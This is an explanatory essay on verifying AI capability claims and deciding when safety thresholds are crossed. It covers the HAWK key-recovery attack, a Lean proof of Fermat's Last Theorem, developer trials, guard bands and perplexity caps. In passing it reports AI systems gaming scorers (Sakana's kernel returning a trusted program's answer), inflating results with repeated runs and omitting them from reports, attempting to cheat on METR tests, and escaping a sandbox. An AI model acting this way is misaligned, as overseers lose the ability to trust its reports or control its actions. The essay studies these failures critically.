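Radar could settle how fast Yeager had flown because it did not use the static holes on the XS-1. A comparable check on an AI claim has to reach the result without the scoring program behind the claim, and preferably without relying on the company that made it. The available checks, with the most independent first, are:

| Check | What it still relies on | What it may not settle |
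|---|---|---|
| A result that anyone can verify directly | Very little | Whether the result is new, and how often the model succeeds |
| A laboratory or field outcome | A competent and honest laboratory | Which part of the process deserves the credit |
| A controlled trial with people | Participants who follow the rules | Whether other people, tasks or newer models would give the same result |
| Repetition of the test by outsiders | The original tasks and often the original scorer | Any fault in those tasks or that scorer |

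The most independent checks are usually the narrowest. A stolen secret key proves only that one attack works, while a benchmark covers hundreds of tasks but may score many of them wrongly.

### The attack on HAWK

Some results are hard to find but easy to check. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can confirm them with one multiplication.

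An attack on a code can be just as easy to confirm. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Many cryptographers saw it as a successor to the Falcon scheme, according to the workshop slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

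On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster way to recover a HAWK secret key. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. That is few enough to run in practice, so a sceptic can create a new pair of keys, give the program only the public one, and check whether it produces a working secret key.

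The attack still takes too much computation to run on the larger versions, so the evidence for those is a mathematical argument, which takes an expert to check. Straznickas and Weis (2026) showed in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can recover a key by repeatedly finding the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For HAWK-512, the lattice has 257 dimensions.

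The experts who checked the attack included HAWK's designers, who had good reason to look for a mistake, whereas Republic had reason not to look for one when it announced the P-47's speed. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July after confirming that the attack roughly halves the size of the lattice problem an attacker has to solve. Qtonic Quantum (2026) puts the withdrawal about 17 hours after the public announcement, and says another cryptographer had confirmed the result within about five hours. The designers had known of the attack since June, so they had more than 17 hours to check it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also acknowledged the finding, although some of the designers worked there.

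The attack proves that Mythos Preview could break this scheme with about 60 hours of work, $100,000 of computing and some help in managing the project. It does not show how often the model would succeed against other schemes. Anthropic reports gains of less than tenfold against three other designs and does not say how many searches found nothing. The company and several universities built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for models to attack, to measure the ability more generally. The benchmark could give a success rate, but only for the ciphers it includes and under its scoring rule.

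A second result from the same model, a faster attack on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, was much harder to check. The weakened form has 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack needs the encrypted versions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. The model found it in about a week. Two researchers, neither a cryptographer, then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. By contrast, they could test the model's attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, by picking a random key and waiting for the program to recover it.

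A test could also easily have missed the model's ability in the AES work. An evaluator who recorded only the first runs would have scored it zero, because the model declined to try and responded that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. It began to make progress after a researcher told it that models tend to give up on the problem too early.

### The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

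The attack on HAWK did not refute its designers' published security proof. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the designers had proved that forging signatures was at least as hard as solving a certain puzzle, but had overestimated how hard the puzzle was. A proof guarantees only what it states, even when a computer has checked it.

In 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step. The proof runs to 13 million lines, so human readers would have struggled to check it.

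A reader who trusts the kernel still has to check that the formal statement means what it should and that the proof relies on no extra assumption. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. An outside program confirmed that this line matches the version in Lean's main community library, and a separately written checker accepted the proof. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a long-running project to formalise the same theorem, agreed that it made "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

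The check on the axioms turned out to be important. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a few lines of nonsense that Lean appeared to accept. The proof exploited a bug in how Lean cuts up text. When a program tried to extract a piece of text at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code gave the whole text. Together, these results implied that an empty string was not empty, and one can prove anything from a contradiction.

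The false proof relied on a shortcut that trusts the compiled code, not on a fault in the kernel. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms showed this shortcut as a fourth axiom. Anthropic's proof has no such axiom, so it cannot have used the same shortcut. But a reader who looked only for Lean's tick marks would have accepted both proofs.

Claude followed a later, simplified account of the first correct proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995, so its work is not evidence that it could have discovered the argument. The work also doesn't show what the model can do without the right tools. The first attempts failed when the agents lost track of the project, and the team succeeded only after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which.

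### Correct solutions that were not new

A proof checker cannot establish whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on 11 more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post.

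The mathematics in those papers could have been correct, so checking it again would not have exposed the mistake. Bloom caught it because he knew what "open" meant in his own catalogue. Finding forgotten papers is a useful ability, but it is different from solving the problems.

The retraction was not evidence about what later models could do. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's account of the HAWK attack, researchers had used Google's Gemini to solve several Erdős problems that really were open, and OpenAI's researchers had used GPT to settle the unit distance conjecture, a particularly hard one.

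### Laboratory tests of protein designs

Few results in biology can be verified without laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reported laboratory tests of small proteins meant to attach to five target molecules. Onava, a protein company working with OpenAI, made and tested the proteins.

*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 35 of 322 designs, or 10.9%, attached to their targets. Every target had at least one successful design. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18 for IL-17A but only one for TrkA.

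A model cannot make a protein attach to its target by memorising an answer key, so attachment is better evidence of a working design than a high benchmark score. But the 10.9% is a result of the whole process, in which GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes and specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. To measure GPT-6.2's own contribution, a laboratory would have to put shapes from another source through the same later steps.

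The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between that rate and OpenAI's figure, which has a typical chance error of about 1.7 percentage points. But the two projects shared only some of their targets, and some targets are much harder than others, so the comparison does not establish which system designs better.

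In a second experiment, 70% of 182 redesigned antibody fragments attached to their target. That rate was much higher partly because the model was changing pieces of existing antibodies instead of designing a new protein.

On a computer benchmark called MotifBench, an unreleased OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8%. But the laboratory designs came from GPT-6.2, which scored slightly below RFdiffusion, so the higher score doesn't show how the unreleased model's proteins would do in a laboratory. Attachment is also only an early step towards a drug, and OpenAI acknowledged that tests of stability, biological effect and safety were still to come.

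### A trial with experienced developers

Companies that want to know whether AI helps people do their jobs can compare people working with and without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, established software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take. The researchers then chose at random which tasks the programmers could use AI on.

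Random assignment matters because programmers might otherwise save AI for the easiest tasks or the ones they were stuck on. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally hard, so any consistent difference in time should come from the AI.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Economists and machine-learning researchers had also predicted time savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

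The benchmarks of the time could still have been accurate, because most of them measured whether a model could complete a self-contained task that a program could score. In the trial, programmers had to explain the task to the AI, check its work and bring the code up to the standards of a project they already knew very well, so a model that did well on the benchmarks could still slow them down.

The trial also covered few people, who mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tools that are long out of date. The more durable finding is that the programmers misjudged the tools' effect even after using them. A company that asks its staff how much time AI saves them could be misled in the same way.

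METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the real savings were probably larger. Some programmers would no longer take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. For example, if AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 50% on the other half, and the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 30%. If programmers hold back half of the tasks on which AI saves 50%, the trial will show a saving of only about 23%.

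This error grows as AI becomes more useful, much as the XS-1's position error grew as the plane approached Mach 1. But METR could learn about it by asking the participants, and it decided to redesign the trial.

### Outsiders who repeat or inspect a test

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrote programs for graphics chips and supposedly made some of them 10 to 100 times faster. Users soon tried the published code, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, reported that one program listed as 150 times faster was three times slower.

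The system had found a way around the scorer's check, which compared a new program's output with that of a trusted one. According to users who examined the code, the new program could do almost none of the computation and return memory that still held the trusted program's answer. Sakana acknowledged the fault and said it would revise its paper. Outsiders caught the fault quickly because Sakana had released the code and anyone with a suitable chip could time a program separately.

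Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, describes a test in which AI agents act as an airline's customer service staff. A general-purpose agent scored 13 points below one built for the test. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that did not trigger the grader, so the grader scored only about half of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures. Running the test again would have reproduced the gap. Liu closed it by applying the test's own rules to the ungraded conversations, without rerunning any agent.

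Outside evaluators may also depend on the company they are checking. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's many attempts to cheat. METR did its analysis independently and published that warning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post first.

The exaggerated claim may come from the AI system itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI had models invent a way to improve another model's training. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours.

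Both models wrote reports that implied success, but Fable 5 had made no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol had achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. However, its method slowed training, and it had raised its score by repeating nearly identical runs. When the researchers compared methods at similar running times and excluded the repeats, that figure fell to 15%.

The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so repeating runs can make a new method look better even when it does nothing. Both models recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only briefly in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

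The reviewers found all this by comparing the reports with the models' working notes. The reports alone would not have been enough. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a larger study in which 114 of 135 AI-written papers had such problems, and also points to the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

### The experimenters' regress

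Every check in the lower part of the table relies on another instrument, such as a grader, a laboratory test or a reviewer's judgement. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that this can become circular. Scientists judge an instrument by whether it gives the right result, but when they are investigating something new, they may need a good instrument to know what the right result is. He called this the experimenters' regress.

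His main example was the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them with large aluminium bars that should vibrate when a wave passed. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Either there were no waves of that strength or the new detectors were not good enough, and nobody could tell which without already knowing whether the waves were there. Collins concluded that physicists could not settle the dispute from the evidence alone, and settled it partly by judging one another's competence.

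The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). Weber's critics had fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, and their way of analysing the signal worked better than Weber's for those pulses. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals from his detector and one in another laboratory, but the recordings were more than four hours apart because he had confused two time zones. Franklin thought physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result, even if no single reason was conclusive.

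Collins objected that the test with artificial pulses relies on the assumption that gravitational waves affect a detector the way the pulses do, which was part of what Weber disputed. Franklin still has the stronger argument about Weber, because the timing mistake does not depend on what gravitational waves are like. But Collins identified a weakness in any calibration that uses a substitute for the real signal.

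AI researchers now face this problem when they use one model to check another's work. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI systems find known errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of them. In July 2026 the best system found 99% when a paper contained one such error. This is good evidence that the system can find the kinds of mistakes the researchers listed, but weaker evidence that it can find kinds nobody thought to list, for the reason Collins gave.

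The regress is barely a problem for the attack on HAWK-256, since the recovered key either works or does not. It matters much more for a claim that a model is good at cryptography in general, or that it will behave safely. People can then choose which results to question based on what they expected. Each grading fault that Liu found had produced a plausible number, so people had little reason to look for it.

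### How scientists calibrated thermometers

The first makers of thermometers had no correct temperatures to compare their readings with. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they would have needed a thermometer they could already trust. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how scientists overcame this problem.

They began with the senses. A device whose liquid rose in things that felt hotter could rank objects by temperature but not assign them numbers. Next they looked for events that always happened at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. This was hard because water can heat past its usual boiling point before it boils, and the temperature of the steam turned out to be steadier than that of the water. With two fixed points, they could mark a scale between them. The new instruments were then reliable enough to correct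 the senses that had first justified them, for example when a cellar felt warm in winter and cool in summer.

The scale between the fixed points was still a guess. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test it without knowing any true temperature. If a type of thermometer measures temperature correctly, two thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air of different densities. He therefore preferred air. Chang points out that Regnault's results counted against mercury but did not prove the air thermometer right.

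AI evaluators can use Regnault's method. Two teams could write separate tests of the same skill from the same instructions and give both to the same models. If the tests rank the models differently by more than chance would explain, at least one test is unreliable, and evaluators can tell this without knowing the models' true ability. Tests that agree may still share a fault. For example, models that have memorised similar questions could score too high on both.

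Fixed points are harder to find for AI tests than for thermometers, because a set of questions becomes easier for later models once the answers are in their training data, while the boiling point of water stays the same however often scientists measure it. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity, so different kinds of thermometer agreed more closely as they improved. AI ability may not be a single quantity. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in software engineering, and better tests may never make those two rankings agree.

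### What "capability" means without a test

Speed is defined as distance divided by time, without reference to airspeed indicators. If capability were simply the score on a test, nothing outside the test could correct it. The physicist Percy Bridgman defended a view of this kind in 1927, arguing that a scientific concept means no more than the operations used to measure it.

In practice, AI researchers treat capability as something separate from the test score. They call a model's score too high when it has memorised the answers, which makes sense only if the score is meant to measure something else. This is usually the model's chance of success on a kind of task under stated conditions, such as the tools, time and help available. For a narrow task, capability can be defined nearly as clearly as speed. For example, anyone with the money can find out whether a system can recover a HAWK-256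 key for less than $100,000.

Broader abilities are harder to check. A figure for "ability in cryptanalysis" has to combine success on many ciphers, and somebody must decide how much each one counts. A bank might give most weight to the ciphers it uses, and a mathematician to attacks that need new ideas. They could reach different figures from the same results without either making a mistake, whereas if two radar operators disagreed about the XS-1's speed, at least one of them had to be wrong.

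Some abilities have a clear definition but no acceptable way to measure them. For example, a model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon if that person could get further with it than without it. A full trial of this would be as straightforward in principle as METR's trial with programmers, but nobody should run it. Evaluators have to use written questions or harmless laboratory tasks instead, and they cannot check how far those results are from the real outcome.

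## Deciding whether an AI safety threshold has been crossed

A developer has to decide whether to add safeguards even when no outside check can settle what its model can do. The decision then depends largely on whether the evidence has to show that the model is above the threshold or that it is below, and a reading close to the threshold may show neither.

Historians expect anyone who claims an early supersonic flight to prove it. Mutke could not, and leaving his claim unproved harms nobody. The same standard would be risky for a model that might help someone make a weapon, because the model would go without extra safeguards until somebody proved that it needed them. The incentives also differ. Republic had something to gain from announcing that its P-47 had passed the speed of sound, while a developer that reports that its model has crossed a safety threshold takes on extra work and cost.

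### Guard bands

Laboratories face a similar decision whenever they certify that a product meets a limit. The standard guide is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), usually known as JCGM 106, from an international committee on measurement. An inspector who follows it doesn't simply compare the reading with the limit. He sets a stricter limit for the reading, and the margin between the two is called a guard band. For a quantity that must stay below some maximum, ISOBudgets' *Guard Banding* gives the rule as:

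acceptance limit = specification limit − guard band

The width depends on how often the inspector is willing to pass a bad item, typically 2% or 5% of the time. The same guide, also published as ISO/IEC (2012), calls the risk of passing a bad item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In AI, the consumer's risk is that a developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, and the producer's risk is that it adds unnecessary safeguards to a harmless one.

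A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. In the examples in LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, a laboratory measuring nickel in steel wants to be sure before it accepts a batch, while one testing for a banned substance wants to be sure before it reports a violation. Laboratories can choose between such rules, but *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, requires them to account for the uncertainty.

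### A score of 45% against a threshold of 50%

Suppose that a policy requires safeguards for any model that would succeed on at least 50% of tasks of some dangerous kind. The developer gives its model 100 of these tasks, and it succeeds on 45. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The score is below the threshold, but a model exactly at the threshold would score 45% or less about 18% of the time. To keep that risk to 5% or less, the developer needs a guard band of 1.645 standard errors, or 8.2 points. It can then conclude that the model is below the threshold only if the score is below about 42%. To conclude with the same confidence that the model has crossed the threshold, it would need a score above about 58%. A score of 45% is between these limits, so it doesn't support either conclusion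 at that confidence level.

Because of the guard band, a model with a true success rate of 40%, well below the threshold, would still score too high to count as below it nearly four times in ten.

More tasks would help, since the standard error shrinks. With 400 tasks, the developer could clear any model that scored below about 46%, including this one. But that assumes that the test is right on average. Suppose instead that it might read up to 5 points too low, perhaps because the evaluators used poor prompts or because the model held back when it recognised a test. The developer then has to subtract those 5 points as well:

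| Number of tasks | Standard error (points) | Score needed to clear the model if the test has no bias | Score needed if the test may read 5 points low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | below 41.8% | below 36.8% |
| 400 | 2.5 | below 45.9% | below 40.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | below 49.2% | below 44.2% |

In the last column, the limit never rises above 45%, however many tasks the developer adds, so this test can't clear a model that scores 45%.

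An allowance of five points may be far too small. Different connecting software raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, and a developer that had to allow for an error of that size would need a score below 13% even with unlimited tasks. A developer cannot choose a guard band without some estimate of how large the error might be. The NACA engineers were briefly in this position in October 1947, when their second analysis of the same cockpit reading raised their estimate of Yeager's speed from Mach 0.957 to Mach 0.997.

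The ISO/IEC metrology guide avoids the problem by covering only single quantities that have an essentially unique true value, such as the length of a gauge block. It isn't obvious that ability in chemistry has such a value. The guide also has a method for large numbers of nearly identical items, where a factory can learn from experience how often its inspections go wrong. An AI developer can't rely on its record in the same way, because each new model differs from the last in ways that may change the test's error.

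### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had not applied to any earlier model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and harder to steal. Separate programs check users' prompts and the model's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to run a copy. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the weights.

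Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4's abilities required the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need that standard. It could not rule out that Opus 4 did, so it turned the safeguards on and continued testing.

Anthropic's policy already required the higher standard if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. This creates a guard band of unspecified width. Anthropic called its decision to apply that standard to Opus 4 proactive, but the policy would have required it anyway unless the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

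It also gave the practical reason that it could test and improve the safeguards before they became necessary. It kept the option of removing them if later tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The decision drew criticism over ASL-4, the next level up, which Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on an effective altruism forum, says that the policy in force in May 2025 had no public definition of ASL-4, even though Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even if the revision was reasonable, outsiders could not check whether a model was below ASL-4 without a public definition of it.

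### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes another of Anthropic's thresholds as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the speed at which AI capabilities improve. The danger is that AI systems could build their successors faster than people can supervise them.

No single test measures this speed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI could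 speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

METR based its own view on other evidence, including its tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Readers of the risk report could not have checked much themselves because, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, the report depended heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published.

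By August the readings were much closer to the threshold. Anthropic still rated this risk "low" but was less confident, because its best tests had reached their ceilings, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version of the company's report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the wording of the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

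A figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, a gap far smaller than the likely error in any such estimate. The public wording seemed to rule out a crossing, but the private evidence did not support that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

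### METR's assessment and Anthropic's decision

METR published that review on 5 November together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

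The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR compared progress since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Best estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval around it | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
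| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These figures are a real example of the problem with the 45% score. The interval extends well below and well above the threshold of 2, so the index cannot show whether the threshold has been crossed. More test results would narrow the interval but would not settle which analysis is right. METR offered two explanations for the lower estimate when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

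The answer also depends on whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, but called this judgement very uncertain. If only AI's part counts, an overall pace of 1.9 times becomes about 1.7 times.

The public has only part of the evidence. METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument. But other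 researchers could have proposed interpretations that METR and Anthropic had missed.

Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and announced in a further amendment on 10 November that it had met it. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

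In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But readers now have to ask which meaning Anthropic intends whenever it says that it has or has not met the threshold.

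### For and against acting early

The best argument for Anthropic's two decisions is that tests can read too low for reasons that evaluators discover only afterwards, so a developer that waits for proof is relying on its least reliable evidence. Safeguards also take time to build, and a forecast gives the developer time to prepare them. If progress has doubled in speed, the six months between risk reports now bring as much change as a year did before, and a reading well below the threshold in one report could be well above it in the next.

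Anthropic took more steps of this kind on 30 November. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no particular security incident had prompted the delay.

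OpenAI acted on a different kind of evidence in September 2026. It paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. An escape proves that the agent could get out of that sandbox, so nobody has to infer the ability from a test score. But a company that waits for an escape before acting has already lost control of a model, and a long period without escapes would not prove that the next model is safe. OpenAI said that the pause had "a real competitive cost" and gave this as a reason for rules that all developers share.

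Early action can make the threshold less useful. If a developer adds safeguards whether it knows a model is dangerous or is merely unsure, outsiders learn little about the model from the safeguards. People may also stop taking the threshold seriously if a company announces that a model has met it and nothing visible follows. Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change or get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically has not. He would rather they honoured thresholds in every case, because a commitment means little if a company can set it aside whenever it disagrees with the result.

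Anthropic's published version history shows three new versions of its policy taking effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Some revision is sensible while people are still learning how to write these rules, but it makes it harder to tell whether a company has come closer to the threshold or the threshold itself has changed.

The objection about checking seems more serious. Outsiders with the tasks and the model can rerun a test, but they can't rerun a company's forecast about models that don't exist yet. The current pace also looks different from outside. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added recent internal models, and that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in speed.

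This is a reason to hold precautionary decisions to a higher standard, but not to avoid making them. Anthropic could have published the forecast behind its November announcement and said what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Its safeguards for Opus 4 would have been easier to judge if it had stated how far below the threshold the model had to be to go without them.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

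The thresholds so far depend on tests or estimates that each company chooses. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that all developers could use. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for comparing models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

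To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. Lower figures are better. Developers usually measure them after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge amount of text, and before any later training.

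Altman and Brockman would allow looser limits as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin notes that their post does not say where to set the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one exceeded it.

Perplexity has some clear advantages. For a fixed text, it is a single number with one true value, so it fits the metrology guide's conditions much better than "ability in chemistry" does. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it has also remained useful while many benchmarks have reached their ceilings. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes Cotra calling perplexity a natural thing to track and limit. Another METR employee quoted there prefers it to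 a limit on computing power, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica reports that Anthropic was also concerned that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the delay to work out better training methods.

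OpenAI's models support the objection about what perplexity leaves out. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Perplexity barely changed despite this gain in capability, so a limit set just below that loss would have allowed both models. Don't Worry About the Vase makes a similar point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart but differed little on OpenAI's graph.

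Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether they would, particularly if companies put all their effort into whatever the cap did not cover.

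Comparing different companies' models is also harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the values of −ln(p) add up to 500 for each. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens has a loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4. One that splits it into 200 longer tokens has a loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. OpenAI changed how it splits text with GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had used only a small amount of test text.

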